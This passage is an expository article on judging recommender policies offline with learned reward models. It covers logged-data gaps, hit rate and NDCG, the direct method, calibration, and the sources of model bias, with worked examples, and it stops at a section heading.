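# Judging recommendation policies offline with an ensemble of learned reward models

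## What has to be estimated when a recommender is evaluated offline?

A recommender system is software that chooses which items to show a person, such as the next film on a streaming service or the products beside a shopping basket. Teams revise these systems constantly and need to know whether each new version would do better with real users than the old one. Offline evaluation means estimating this from stored records, before any user sees the new version. One way is to train models that predict how users respond to items, and to score the new version by those predictions. The score's usefulness depends on the quantity it is meant to estimate, which the stored records do not contain.

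### Policies, logs and policy value

When a system recommends something it has some information about the user, such as viewing history and the time of day. This is the context, x. A policy is a rule, possibly random, that picks an item a given the context, and π(a|x) is the probability that it picks a. The user responds, and the operator turns the response into a number, the reward r: perhaps 1 for a click and 0 otherwise, perhaps a star rating or the minutes watched. The policy value is the average reward the policy would earn if real users saw its recommendations:

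V(π) = E[r], where x comes from the users who turn up and a comes from π(a|x).

Chidambaram, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Post-Training for Generative Recommenders*, set up the problem in this form, called a contextual bandit. They treat each recommendation as independent of the others and count only the immediate reward. This is a simplification, because tonight's film may change what the viewer wants tomorrow. Jeunen, Potapov and Ustimenko (2024), in *On (Normalised) Discounted Cumulative Gain as an Off-Policy Evaluation Metric*, note that most systems also show a ranked list, where the response to one item can depend on its neighbours. The notation still works if a stands for the whole list, but then a thousand films yield roughly 10^30 ordered lists of ten.

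A policy can be as simple as a bestseller chart or as complex as a generative recommender, which produces the next item as a language model produces the next token. *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers* (2026) describes a design in which every item has a short string of codes in a language model's vocabulary. The prompt lists the codes of the user's recent items, and the model generates the codes of its recommendation in order. Multiplying the probabilities of the successive codes gives π(a|x), as in the formula of *S-GRec* (2026), a system for recommending advertisements.

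### The missing responses

A running recommender logs each event as a triple (x, a, r) of the context, the item shown and the reward, which records the user's response. The policy running at the time is the logging policy, π0, and averaging the logged rewards gives an estimate of its value, V(π0). Estimating the value of a new policy, called the target policy, is harder because it would have shown other items, and each event records the user's response only to the item shown.

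Suppose a film service has three titles to offer people who have just finished a thriller on a Friday evening: another thriller, a comedy and a documentary. The logging policy, π0, shows the thriller 95% of the time, the comedy 5% of the time and the documentary never. After 1,000 such evenings, the log contains 950 showings of the thriller with 95 clicks, and 50 showings of the comedy with 2 clicks, so π0 gets about 0.097 clicks per recommendation. The value of a target policy that always shows the documentary is the documentary's click rate. That rate might be 20% or 1%, and the log would look the same in both cases, even after another million evenings under π0. Any offline estimate of this policy's value therefore depends on an assumption connecting the documentary to something that was shown.

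A calculation in *Offline Evaluation of Reward-Optimizing Recommender Systems* (Aouali, Benhalloum and colleagues, 2021) suggests that even a very large log with some exploration leaves most items without a recorded response in a given context. Suppose there are about a million items, a thousand equally common contexts and a billion logged events, and the logging policy shows its top-ranked item 99% of the time and explores in the remaining 1%. Each context then has a million events, of which ten thousand are explorations, spread over a million items. At least 99% of the items have no recorded response in that context, and most of the others have only one. Public datasets are similarly sparse. In the Amazon Books data that Chidambaram and colleagues use, the average user has 14.47 interactions and the catalogue has 695,762 items, so a typical user has responded to about 0.002% of it.

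Which ratings are missing also depends on people's tastes. People who dislike horror films mostly avoid them, and a system that has detected the dislike stops recommending them, so the horror ratings in a log come largely from people who like horror. The average of those ratings overestimates how everyone else would rate the films. Statisticians call such data "missing not at random", and a larger log collected the same way has the same bias.

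### Live tests

The direct way to learn V(π) is to run π. In an A/B test, the operator assigns users at random to the old policy or the new one and compares the average rewards. Random assignment makes the groups alike except for the policy and chance differences. Real users respond to both policies, so the comparison needs no assumption about unseen responses.

Jeunen and colleagues give three reasons not to test every candidate policy online. Engineers have to bring the new policy up to production standard before it can serve anyone, the test runs for days or weeks before a difference becomes statistically clear, and a poor policy gives users a worse service in the meantime. Tests take this long because detecting a small difference requires a large sample. If 2% of recommendations get a click and the team wants to detect a rise to 2.02%, a common rule of thumb puts the sample size for each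 group at sixteen times the variance of the reward divided by the square of the difference, or about 7.8 million recommendations. Actual tests are of similar size. *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact* (Wilm and Normann, 2025) reports a two-week experiment at the online retailer OTTO with five groups of about 5.3 million impressions each.

Researchers produce dozens of candidates at a time. Parajuli, Vaez Barenji and Ekstrand (2026), in *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems*, compared 123 model configurations on a single dataset. At OTTO's pace of five every two weeks, testing them all live would take 50 weeks. Companies therefore usually use offline scores to pick a few promising candidates and run A/B tests only on those, as Aouali and colleagues describe. Academic researchers seldom have users to test on, so the offline score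 is often their only evidence.

### Hit rate and NDCG

The most familiar offline scores measure how well a model predicts events that the evaluator has hidden from it, rather than estimating V(π). Suppose Mara has watched five films. The evaluator gives the model the first four, hides the fifth, and has the model rank the whole catalogue for her. Hit rate at K, or HR@K, is the share of such cases in which the hidden item ranks in the top K. Normalised discounted cumulative gain, or NDCG@K, also depends on the item's exact rank. With one hidden item at rank k, a case scores 1/log2(k+1) if k is at most K and zero otherwise, and NDCG@K is the average over cases. If Mara's fifth film ranks first, her case contributes 1 to both HR@10 and NDCG@10. If it ranks third, her case contributes 1 to HR@10 but 1/log2(4), or 0.5, to NDCG@10. If it ranks twelfth, her case contributes zero to both.

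These measure agreement with what Mara did under the old policy, when she chose among films that it put in front of her or that she searched for herself. Suppose the service never showed her the documentary, and she would have loved it. A model that ranks the documentary first and her actual fifth film 12th scores zero, although its recommendation was better. The measures can also give too much credit. A hit on a film that Mara abandoned after ten minutes counts as much as a hit on her favourite, unless the evaluator filters the events, as Chidambaram and colleagues do by testing only on items that users rated 4.5 or higher. Even then, the filter applies only to films that Mara watched, so it adds no information about the ones she was never offered.

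Evaluation on withheld interactions therefore assumes that a model's ability to predict those interactions correlates with the quality of its recommendations, as the survey *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2026) states. Parajuli and colleagues tested this assumption on unusually complete data. For KuaiRec, a dataset from a Chinese short-video platform, researchers had shown 1,411 users nearly all of 3,327 videos, so hardly any responses were missing. For the film-rating dataset MovieLens, 51 users had stated their interest in a pooled set of recommended films. The team ranked the same models by NDCG twice, first on withheld events from the ordinary sparse log and then on the dense data. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings order every pair alike and −1 when one reverses the other.

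On MovieLens, the highest correlation between the two rankings under any design was 0.43, so they put about 71% of pairs in the same order, ignoring ties. The model that ranked first on the dense data for short lists ranked no higher than 23rd on withheld events. On KuaiRec, every correlation was negative, from −0.17 to −0.59, and picking the winner by withheld events would have been worse than picking at random.

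The reversal on KuaiRec is not enough to show that held-out metrics usually point the wrong way. The split ignored time order, some of the models treated the fraction of a video watched as a rating, and Parajuli and colleagues did not isolate the cause. Dense feedback is also not a live test. Wilm and Normann ran a live test and got a much more favourable result. A 1% rise in Recall@20, the share of withheld clicks that the model ranks in its top twenty, went with a 0.9% rise in the live click rate. However, their five groups all received recommendations from one neural network at five settings of a trade-off between clicks and orders, and candidates this similar are probably the easiest case for a proxy. The result also depended on the choice of reward, since the same 1% rise went with a 0.2% fall in the share of clicks that led to an order.

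Some of the mismatch comes from which events the metric counts. Jeunen and colleagues distinguish organic interactions, which users make on their own and which hit rate typically relies on, from experimental ones, which are responses to recommendations. They derive conditions under which discounted cumulative gain, computed from logged recommendations and corrected for how much exposure each item got, is an unbiased estimate of live reward. On a large platform, it tracked live reward closely. The normalised version did not, and they prove that normalising can reverse the order of two methods. With a single hidden item, as in Mara's case, the normalising factor is 1, so this problem does not arise. But one of the conditions is that the logging policy gave some exposure to every item the target policy would show, and it gave the documentary none.

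Using responses to recommendations does not by itself make an offline estimate reliable, as an older live test shows. In *Comparing Offline and Online Evaluation Results of Recommender Systems*, Rehorek, Biza and colleagues (2018) tried three policies on a small share of users at the streaming service Showmax. They also scored each policy by replay, which keeps only the logged events in which the candidate would have recommended the item that was actually shown. The policy with the highest live click rate, 6.21%, got a replay estimate of 1.26%. The other two had live rates of 5.46% and 3.84% and replay estimates of 5.16% and 3.69%, so replay ranked the best policy last. Rehorek and colleagues attribute this to the log, which came from a production policy nearly identical to the winner. When a policy unlike production happens to agree with it on an item, the item tends to be a safe choice,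 which raises that policy's estimate. That explains why the other two scored well, but it is less clear why a near-copy of production, scored on events where the two agreed, fell so far below production's own 6.06%.

### Reward models as judges

Another approach is to predict the missing responses. A reward model r̂(x,a) is trained on logged events to predict the reward for a given context x and item a. An ensemble is a set of reward models, called its members, that predict the same reward but were trained differently. The judge is the reward model or ensemble that an evaluator uses to score and compare policies. The direct method computes the simplest score by averaging the judge's predictions over the items that the target policy would show. The main alternative, inverse propensity scoring (IPS), reweights the logged rewards instead.

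Unlike hit rate, a reward model estimates the reward itself, and it gives an estimate even for the documentary, perhaps because the log contains similar films or viewers who watch them. That estimate may not be accurate. Chidambaram and colleagues use a single reward model to judge recommendation policies. Few published studies test an ensemble for this purpose, and much of what researchers know about ensembles of reward models comes from work on language models.

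"Judge" can also mean a language model prompted to assess recommendations, rather than a learned reward model. In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Reliable and Explainable Offline Evaluation in Top-K Recommendation* (2026), the language model is told to be strict and impartial. It labels each recommended item 0 or 1 for relevance and gives a one-sentence reason, and the labels are used to compute metrics such as NDCG. This doesn't require logged rewards, and the labels are judgments of relevance, so a relevance score of 0.6 is not a forecast that 60% of users will click. Such a judge can assess new items that the log doesn't cover, but there is little evidence so far that it orders policies correctly. In *Offline A/B Testing of Slate Recommendation Systems with LLMs* (2025), a language-model judge's ranking of six recommenders agreed with a reference measure of utility at a τ between 0.00 and 0.40, depending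 on how that measure weighed accuracy against diversity. With only fifteen pairs to compare, none of those values was statistically significant.

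## How does a reward model turn logged events into a score for a policy?

The direct method scores a policy by averaging a reward model's predictions over the items the policy would show. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (Dudík, Langford and Li, 2011) already treated modeling the reward as one of two established ways to evaluate a new policy from past data, along with modeling the logging policy. The averaging is simple, and most of the decisions that shape the score come before it, starting with what counts as a reward.

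### From events to a reward label

Training a reward model requires converting each logged event, such as a click, seconds of playback, a like or a purchase, into a single number. *GenPage* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on generating the whole Netflix homepage with one model, describes Netflix's internal "reward system" for this conversion. A series that someone binge-watches in a night gets a higher reward than a film they watch for ten minutes, and a title they abandon gets a negative reward. Netflix tunes the conversion through A/B tests so that it tracks long-term satisfaction. The reward system can't label a page without users' responses to it, so the reward model learns to predict the labels and can then score pages that nobody has seen.

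The video platform Kuaishou uses simpler labels for its live streams. In *Reward Guided Decoding for Generative Recommendation*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) record whether a viewer clicked, watched for a long time, followed the streamer or sent a gift. An hour-long view with no gift is a positive example for the long-view label and a negative one for the gift label.

The label a reward model is trained to predict determines which policies can score well. Yang and colleagues steered a recommender towards one kind of response at a time, then used the platform's deployed ranking model to predict how viewers would respond to the resulting candidates. Steering towards clicks raised the predicted click rate by 3.23%. Steering towards gifts raised the predicted gift rate by 5.66% and lowered the predicted click rate by 0.62%. Reward models trained on clicks and on gifts would therefore rank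 different versions first, even if each predicted its own label perfectly.

Those figures are predictions, but a live test at Tencent showed a similar trade-off. In *Multi-Task Fusion via Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Recommender Systems*, Zhang, Qi and colleagues (2022) defined the reward as a weighted sum of play time, the fraction of the video played, and interactions such as likes and comments. Compared with their standard weights, a policy trained with more weight on play time raised time in the app by 0.037% but cut the share of plays with a positive interaction by 0.241%. More weight on interactions raised time in the app by 0.333% and the share of plays with a positive interaction by 0.534%. They tested significance against an older baseline rather than between the weightings, so the smallest of these differences may be noise.

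Shao (2026), in *Uncertainty as Remedy*, describes these behaviours as partial proxies for satisfaction that often conflict with one another. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*, instead ask viewers directly, with a one-tap question under the video: "Are you satisfied with this video?" But Kuaishou shows the question on only about 0.5% of views, and viewers answer it fewer than 2% of the time, so fewer than one view in 10,000 produces a label. The question also appears only after seven seconds or half the video, so viewers who skip a video at once never see it.

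Another option is to infer satisfaction from what users do next. Zhou, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *SaFRO*, built such a label for searches on Kuaishou:

label = (1 − reworded) × [α · exp(−g/T) + (1 − α) · returned]

Here "reworded" is 1 if the user follows up with a related query and 0 otherwise, "returned" is 1 if the user comes back the next day, and g is the time until the next search divided by a typical gap for that user. The constants α and T set how much the gap matters. Dividing by a typical gap accounts for heavy users, who search often whether or not they are satisfied. The label is sensible on average, but it has an obvious flaw. Someone who gives up on a search in frustration, types nothing further and opens the app again the next morning gets a fairly high label, and an accurate reward model would predict that label.

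Sometimes the outcome that matters arrives too late to use. At the online marketplace Thumbtack, a notification may lead to a conversion, such as a purchase or a booking, only weeks later, so the team trains on a faster proxy. Lee, Dash and colleagues (2026), in *When Offline Evaluation Misleads*, used synthetic data to show how badly a proxy can fail. They built one that had a 0.77 correlation with conversion across individual events, but boosted it most for the messages with the lowest conversion rates. A policy that chose the message with the highest average proxy got 50% fewer conversions than one that chose messages at random. A reward model trained on this proxy would have ranked the first policy higher. Lee and colleagues therefore also check how each message's average proxy correlates with its average outcome. In Thumbtack's own data this correlation was −0.80, which suggests the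 same problem, but there were only five messages and the uncertainty was wide.

### Inputs, fitting and calibration

A reward model takes as input the context and a description of the item, such as its identity and content. Minutes watched can be the label but not an input, because they are unknown for an item that has not been shown.

How the model represents items determines whether it can learn anything about an item missing from the log. Aouali (2026), in *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces*, distinguishes two linear designs. A joint model predicts φ(x,a)ᵀθ, where φ(x,a) lists features of the user and item together, and θ is one set of weights for the whole catalogue. A disjoint model predicts φ(x)ᵀθ_a, with features of the user only and separate weights for every item. A disjoint model has no events from which to estimate weights for the documentary that the film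 service never showed, unless it also uses data from other items. A joint model can apply what it learned from other films about length, subject or cast. Aouali notes that recommenders nevertheless tend to use disjoint models, because good joint features are hard to design. Netflix takes a middle course by combining a representation learned from viewing data with one computed from the synopsis, cast, transcript and video, so a new title has a usable representation before anyone has watched it.

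Fitting means choosing the model's parameters to make its predictions match the labels. For ratings and other continuous rewards, the usual loss over N logged events is the squared error:

(1/N) Σ_i (r_i − r̂(x_i,a_i))²

For clicks and other yes-or-no rewards it is the cross-entropy:

−(1/N) Σ_i [r_i ln r̂(x_i,a_i) + (1 − r_i) ln(1 − r̂(x_i,a_i))]

If the model predicts a click with probability 0.1, the event adds 2.30 to the cross-entropy sum when the user clicks and 0.11 when the user does not. Aouali derives both losses by choosing the parameters that make the observed rewards most probable. This gives the squared error when rewards are normally distributed and the cross-entropy when they are binary. For a group of events that must all get the same prediction, both losses are lowest when that prediction equals the group's average reward, and the direct method relies on this property. If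 50 showings of the comedy got 2 clicks, the best single prediction is 0.04.

Changing the loss can remove this property. One version of GenPage uses the sign of the reward as a yes-or-no label and its size as the weight of the event. Suppose one title earns +3 half the time and −1 otherwise, and another earns +0.3 half the time and −0.1 otherwise. The weighted loss is lowest at a prediction of 0.75 for both titles, although their average rewards are 1 and 0.1. Netflix uses such predictions to choose titles, and they may still be useful for that, but their average would not estimate a policy's value. To score whole pages, Wang and colleagues train a separate model to predict the reward itself.

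Before using a reward model to score policies, an evaluator should check its calibration. A model is calibrated if its predictions match average outcomes. For example, users should finish about 30% of the items that it predicts they have a 0.30 chance of finishing. The evaluator can group held-out events by predicted reward and compare the average prediction in each group with the average logged reward. A cruder check is to score the logging policy with the model and compare the result with the average reward in the log.

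Lahiri, Qin and Liu ran the cruder check on 25 million records from Amazon, where a policy chooses the layout of the search page (*Offline Multi-Objective Optimization (OMOO) in Search Page Layout Optimization Using Off-policy Evaluation*). For a yes-or-no reward, the direct method gave 0.740 and the logged average was 0.744. For two rewards that were mostly zero with occasional large values, it gave 1.18 against a logged 0.57, and 2.15 against 14.16. They got much closer, with 0.49 and 14.02, by having the network model the whole distribution of the reward, including the chance that it is zero, and averaging random draws from it. Averaging many draws should give the same answer as averaging the distribution's means, so the direct method's inputs were probably not true means. This is possibly because the models worked with logarithms of the rewards, since averaging logarithms and then converting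 back does not give the average reward.

A model that passes this check is right on average about the items the logging policy showed. The target policy will show different items, and this distribution shift can make even a well-calibrated model wrong about them.

### Averaging over the policy's choices

To score a target policy, the evaluator takes n contexts that played no part in training the reward model. For each one, the policy supplies its probability of showing each item, and the reward model supplies a prediction for each item. The direct method combines them:

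V̂(π) = (1/n) Σ_i Σ_a π(a|x_i) r̂(x_i,a)

The inner sum is the predicted reward in one context, with each item's prediction weighted by the policy's probability of recommending it. The outer sum averages over contexts. If the policy always picks one item in a given context, the inner sum is the prediction for that item. Logged rewards affect the score only through the training of r̂.

With a large catalogue the inner sum becomes expensive. For 700,000 items and 100,000 contexts, it would take 70 billion predictions. The evaluator can instead draw m items from the policy in each context and average their predictions:

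V̂(π) ≈ (1/n) Σ_i (1/m) Σ_j r̂(x_i,a_ij), where each a_ij comes from π(a|x_i)

On average, this equals the full sum. Even one draw per context is enough if there are many contexts, because the noise from the draws averages out. This version suits a generative recommender well, since its normal random sampling already draws recommendations from its policy.

The draws have to match what users would see. Yang and colleagues report the average predicted reward over a pool of up to 604 candidates that the recommender passes to later stages. Their unsteered recommender scored 0.0557 on click rate for its top 302 candidates and 0.0550 for all 604. These averages are reasonable for comparing candidate pools, but they don't estimate the policy's value because a user sees only a few of the candidates.

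A small example shows how the direct method compares two policies. A service has two equally large user segments, A and B, and the reward is 1 if the user finishes the item and 0 otherwise. The old policy shows item 1 to everyone. The new policy shows item 2 to segment A and item 3 to segment B. The reward model predicts these chances of finishing:

| | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| Segment A | item 1: 0.40 | item 2: 0.30 |
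| Segment B | item 1: 0.32 | item 3: 0.50 |
| Score | 0.36 | 0.40 |

The old policy's score is (0.40 + 0.32)/2 = 0.36 and the new policy's is (0.30 + 0.50)/2 = 0.40, so the new policy scores 0.04 higher. Its predicted score is 0.10 lower in segment A but 0.18 higher in segment B. The result depends heavily on the prediction for item 3. If users in segment B would actually finish it 42% of the time, and the other predictions are right, the policies tie. If the log comes from the old policy, it contains no showings of item 3, so the 0.50 is extrapolated from other data or from the item's features.

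### Lists, pages and sessions

When a policy recommends several items at once instead of one, adding up a separate prediction for each item can give the wrong score. Suppose a page has room for two films. Half the viewers want a thriller tonight and half want a comedy, and each will finish one film only if the page offers the genre they want. Any film shown alone then has a 0.5 chance of being finished, so adding the predictions gives 1.0 both for a page with two thrillers and for a page with one film of each genre. That is correct for the mixed page, where every viewer finishes a film, but too high for the page with two thrillers, where only half do and the true value is 0.5.

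The solution is to train the reward model on whole pages. Netflix defines a page's reward as the sum of the rewards for every title the user saw on it. That sum reflects how the titles affected one another, because it comes from what users did with the complete page. These effects can be large; Wang and colleagues give the example of a "Continue Watching" row near the top, which tends to stop people from browsing further. *DIRECTOR* (2026), a system for generating lists of recommendations, uses the same idea in its training objective, which is the average predicted reward of complete lists sampled from the generator.

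Scoring a whole page with a single number doesn't show which item helped or hurt. Also, so many pages are possible that almost every page a new policy produces will be missing from the log. Wang and colleagues accordingly find that optimising whole pages is harder and needs more data than optimising item by item. The layout policy at Amazon largely avoids the problem of missing pages because it picks from a fixed set of layouts prepared by designers, so each option can appear many times in the log.

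Longer sessions add another difficulty because each recommendation affects which contexts come later. A video that annoys someone may end the session, losing any later rewards. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) describes two ways to extend the direct method. One is to train a second model to predict the next context and then simulate the session step by step, though an error at one step puts the next step in the wrong context. The other is to train a model Q̂(x,a) to predict the total reward from the current recommendation to the end of the session, assuming that the target policy makes all later choices.

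Zhang and colleagues took the second approach at Tencent. They compute the score as in the direct method, but replace r̂ with Q̂ and average over the contexts in which sessions begin. Their policy chooses how to weight several predicted responses when ranking videos, so a is a set of weights rather than a video. They fit Q̂ so that its prediction at each step is close to the immediate reward plus its own discounted prediction at the next step. With the discount factor of 0.95 that they use to train their policy, a reward ten steps away counts for about 60% of an immediate one. Because the training target includes the model's own predictions, an overestimate for a late step can spread to earlier ones. To counter this, they penalise high predictions for choices that are absent from the log.

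Zhang and colleagues then ran four of the reinforcement-learning policies they had scored this way on live users. The offline scores were 5.2, 4.1, 3.0 and −297, and time spent in the app changed by +2.3%, +2.2%, +0.9% and −0.5%, in the same order. They call the offline and online results completely consistent, but that is only true of time in the app. The policy that scored −297 had the largest increase in the rate of positive interactions, at 16.1%, compared with 10.3% for the policy with the highest score, so no single ordering could have matched both live measures. Such an extreme score probably reflects the penalty more than satisfaction.

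### What a confidence interval covers

An evaluator will usually want a margin of error for the score. In the two-segment example, the predicted gain from the new policy is −0.10 for each user in segment A and +0.18 for each user in segment B. Across users, the gain has a mean of 0.04 and a standard deviation of 0.14. With 10,000 contexts, the standard error is 0.14/√10,000 = 0.0014, and a 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.037 to 0.043. With a million contexts, it runs from 0.0397 to 0.0403. Both intervals are well above zero, so the new policy looks almost certain to beat the old one.

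Suppose users in segment B would actually finish item 3 only 40% of the time, and the other three predictions are correct. The new policy is then worth (0.30 + 0.40)/2 = 0.35, less than the old policy's 0.36. The true difference is −0.01, far outside both intervals, and adding more contexts only narrows the interval around the wrong value.

The reason is that the score can be wrong in two ways:

V̂(π) − V(π) = sampling error + model error

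The sampling error comes from using n contexts instead of the whole population of users, and it shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The model error is the average of r̂(x,a) − r(x,a) over the population and the policy's choices, where r(x,a) is the true expected reward. It does not depend on n. In the example, the new policy's model error is half of 0.10, or 0.05. An interval computed from the variation in predictions across contexts measures only the sampling error, because the calculation assumes that r̂ is correct. Resampling the contexts, as in the bootstrap, has the same limitation if the reward model stays fixed. The spread between several trained models can reveal some of the model error, which is the main reason to build an ensemble.

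This is also why a narrow interval is a poor reason to prefer the direct method to its alternatives. *Session-Level Optimization* describes the method as having "uncontrolled bias but generally low variance", and *From Weighting to Modeling* (2026) likewise warns of high bias when the reward model fits poorly. Methods that use logged rewards directly tend to have wider intervals because they have less relevant data. Lee and colleagues point out that if each logged message was chosen at random from five, a policy that always picks one message per user matches the logged message only about a fifth of the time. They still chose not to rely on a reward model alone, because the result would depend on that model being right.

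Model error distorts a comparison between two policies less when it affects both equally. Lahiri and colleagues compared two layout policies that had run in an A/B test, and for one reward their model overestimated both by about 15%. It still ranked them correctly because the errors nearly cancelled, but this is weak evidence because the policies differed so little (9.984 against 9.983). There is less reason to expect errors to cancel in the two-segment example, because the old and new policies never show the same item to the same users.

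## Why does one reward model misjudge a new policy?

With unlimited contexts the sampling error vanishes, and subtracting the policy value from the direct method's score leaves only the model error:

V̂(π) − V(π) = E_x Σ_a π(a|x) [r̂(x,a) − r(x,a)]

Each prediction error affects the score in proportion to how often the target policy shows that item in that context. Dudík and colleagues derived the resulting bias and pointed out that it can be large because evaluators fit the reward model without reference to the target policy, so the model may be accurate mainly for items that the policy doesn't show.

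### Right for the old policy, wrong for the new one

In the film service's log, the thriller was shown 950 times with a click rate of 0.10, and the comedy 50 times with a click rate of 0.04, so the overall rate was 0.097. Suppose these are also the true rates, and a reward model predicts 0.095 for the thriller and 0.135 for the comedy. Its average prediction for the logging policy is 0.95 × 0.095 + 0.05 × 0.135 = 0.097, which matches the log because a small underestimate on a common item offsets a large overestimate on a rare one. But the model gives a policy that always shows the comedy a score of 0.135, when its true value is 0.04. It also ranks that policy above one that always shows the thriller, whose true value is 0.10.

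The training loss barely reflects this mistake. Individual clicks are so unpredictable that even predicting the true click rates gives an average squared error of 0.0874 on this log, and the faulty model's error is only about 0.5% higher. Checking calibration separately for each group would probably reveal the model's error on the comedy, but no such check covers the documentary.

When an evaluator compares two policies, π1 and π2, the error in the difference between their scores is

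E_x Σ_a [π1(a|x) − π2(a|x)] [r̂(x,a) − r(x,a)]

If both policies show an item equally often in some context, the first bracket is zero and the model's error there drops out. Two policies that agree in 90% of contexts can be ranked in the wrong order only because of errors in the other 10%. An error that depends only on the user also drops out, even where the policies differ. Suppose the model overestimates Mara's response to every film by 0.2. Both policies must show her a film, so her contribution to both scores rises by 0.2 and the difference stays the same. The ranking can go wrong when the model's error for the same user varies between items and the policies differ on those items.

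### Where the errors come from

Like the horror ratings, logged rewards in general tend to come from a favourable audience. *When Category Means Move* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect with KuaiRand, a dataset from Kuaishou. For some requests, the platform replaced one video in the user's list with a video drawn at random from a pool of 7,583. The paper compared these random insertions with normal recommendations, keeping only the 12,472 users and 5,486 videos that appeared in both. The average watch ratio, which is the share of a video's length that the user watched, was 0.336 for normal recommendations and 0.133 for random insertions.

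Of the gap between category averages, 27% is attributed to normal recommendations showing a different mix of videos, and 73% to the same videos getting higher watch ratios. Showing videos to viewers who suit them better would explain much of that 73%, though list position and time of viewing may also contribute.

A reward model trained on the normal recommendations would probably overestimate a policy that showed the same videos to a wider audience. The remedy depends on whether the model's context includes everything the logging policy used to choose the audience. If it does, the logged rewards are a fair sample for each context and item, and the model only lacks data on other users. If the logging policy used a signal the model lacks, the logged rewards can be too high even in contexts with thousands of events.

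Comparing policies would cancel some of this bias. When Zhang, Lu and colleagues averaged watch ratios by content category, the normal log was off by 0.194 for a typical category, but by only 0.049 after they removed the shift common to all categories. The category rankings from the normal log and from random insertion had a rank correlation of 0.78 and shared seven of their top ten. Still, 0.049 is more than a third of the average watch ratio under random insertion.

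Logging policies that aim for high rewards also leave gaps in the catalogue. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Douglas, Persson and Provost, 2026) explains that concentrating on high-reward items reduces the variance of later estimates, but the log may then lack information about items that a target policy would show. In KuaiRand, the 12,472 users received about 180,000 normal recommendations from the pool. That was enough to show every video from their random insertions about 25 times, yet 1,788 of those videos never appeared in the normal recommendations.

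A reward model has to extrapolate when it scores items that are rare or absent in its training data, and this "almost surely brings bias", according to *Meta Off-Policy Estimation* (2025). Chidambaram and colleagues add that generative recommenders often learn their item representations purely from user behaviour. A film that almost nobody has watched then has an almost uninformative representation.

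A reward model that is too simple can also fail when no responses are missing. Dudík and colleagues used nine classification datasets, where the correct class reveals the reward for every possible choice. They fitted a linear reward model on half of each dataset and used it to estimate a classifier's error rate on the other half. This approach, called the direct method, was far more biased than two methods that use logged rewards. They attribute the bias to the linear model's poor fit.

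Position causes a different kind of error, because users tend to look at the top of a list and may never reach the bottom. Suppose users click a film 20% of the time when they notice it, but the logging policy always puts it in fifth place, where only 40% of them notice it, so its logged click rate is 8%. A reward model that ignores position will also predict 8% for a target policy that puts the film first, where nearly everyone would notice it and the click rate would be nearly 20%.

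Adding a film's position to the model's inputs helps only if the log contains the same film, or similar ones, in several positions. *SurvEval* (2026), a model for evaluating ranked lists, instead estimates where each user stopped looking. For search advertisements, it takes the last clicked advertisement as the stopping point. For videos, it uses the first position after which every play time falls below a threshold. These rules are reasonable, but a user who saw the rest of the list and disliked all of it looks the same in the data as one who stopped looking.

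Users might also rate the same item differently in another session because of mood or attention, as Chidambaram and colleagues mention. This random variation averages out over many events, but most items have few. After 50 showings, the estimated click rate of an item with a true rate of 4% has a standard error of 2.8 percentage points, and after a single showing the logged rate is either 0% or 100%. Clickbait is a worse problem because more events don't correct it. A misleading title keeps attracting clicks from people who regret them, so the logged reward stays too high.

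Finally, logs go out of date. A reward model trained on a film's opening week learns mainly from people who were waiting for it, and they may respond differently from those who find it months later. In the KuaiRand data, Zhang, Lu and colleagues found no clear drift over 17 days. The corrections they estimated for each category from the first nine days of random insertions reduced the typical error over the next eight days from 0.185 to 0.025. This suggests that a small amount of random exposure can be valuable, though eight days is too short to test for seasonal changes or a new catalogue.

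### Accuracy against simple averages

Chidambaram and colleagues tested how well an actual reward model predicts logged rewards. They attached a small reward-predicting layer to a generative recommender, trained it alongside the recommender, and compared its predictions with three simple averages. The user mean is a user's average past reward, the item mean is an item's average across users, and the global mean is the average of all rewards. Lower values are better in this table:

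| Dataset | Error measure | User mean | Item mean | Global mean | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 1M | squared | 1.0784 | 0.9179 | 1.2394 | 1.2166 |
| | absolute | 0.8232 | 0.7619 | 0.9268 | 0.8680 |
| MovieLens 20M | squared | 0.9550 | 0.8898 | 1.0939 | 0.8963 |
| | absolute | 0.7588 | 0.7320 | 0.8423 | 0.7307 |
| Amazon Books | squared | 1.1578 | 0.7290 | 1.1868 | 1.1067 |
| | absolute | 0.7411 | 0.5651 | 0.8636 | 0.8140 |
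| Netflix | squared | 2.412 | 2.568 | 2.568 | 2.486 |
| | absolute | 2.112 | 2.442 | 2.451 | 1.916 |

On MovieLens 1M, the reward model's squared error was a third higher than the item mean's and only 2% lower than the global mean's. The model did even worse relative to the item mean on Amazon Books and roughly tied with it on MovieLens 20M. It did better on Netflix. Chidambaram and colleagues write that the model had the lowest squared error there and performed comparably to the item mean, but in their table the user mean has the lowest squared error and the model has the lowest absolute error, 22% below the item mean's.

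The poor results on MovieLens 1M and Amazon Books are probably due more to this model than to reward models in general. A model that takes the item's identity as input could learn to reproduce the item mean, so with enough data a well-fitted one should do at least as well as that mean.

A predictor can have a low error in this test and still be poor at comparing policies. The user mean had the lowest squared error on Netflix data, but it predicts the same reward for every item for a given user, so it would give every policy the same score. The item mean can distinguish between policies, but it gives the highest score to a policy that shows everyone the same top-rated film. A model that overestimates or underestimates how generously each user rates could have a large squared error and still rank policies correctly, because those errors cancel when policies are compared.

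The test also measures accuracy on items that users chose and rated, whereas the model's bias depends on the items that the target policy would show. On MovieLens 1M, the average user rated 166 of 3,706 films (4.5%). If a policy recommends films a user has not rated, its score depends on predictions that the test did not cover. When Chidambaram and colleagues used the same model to score policies, the scores did not track hit rate or NDCG, even though they had trained some of those policies against the model.

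### Training for the target policy's items

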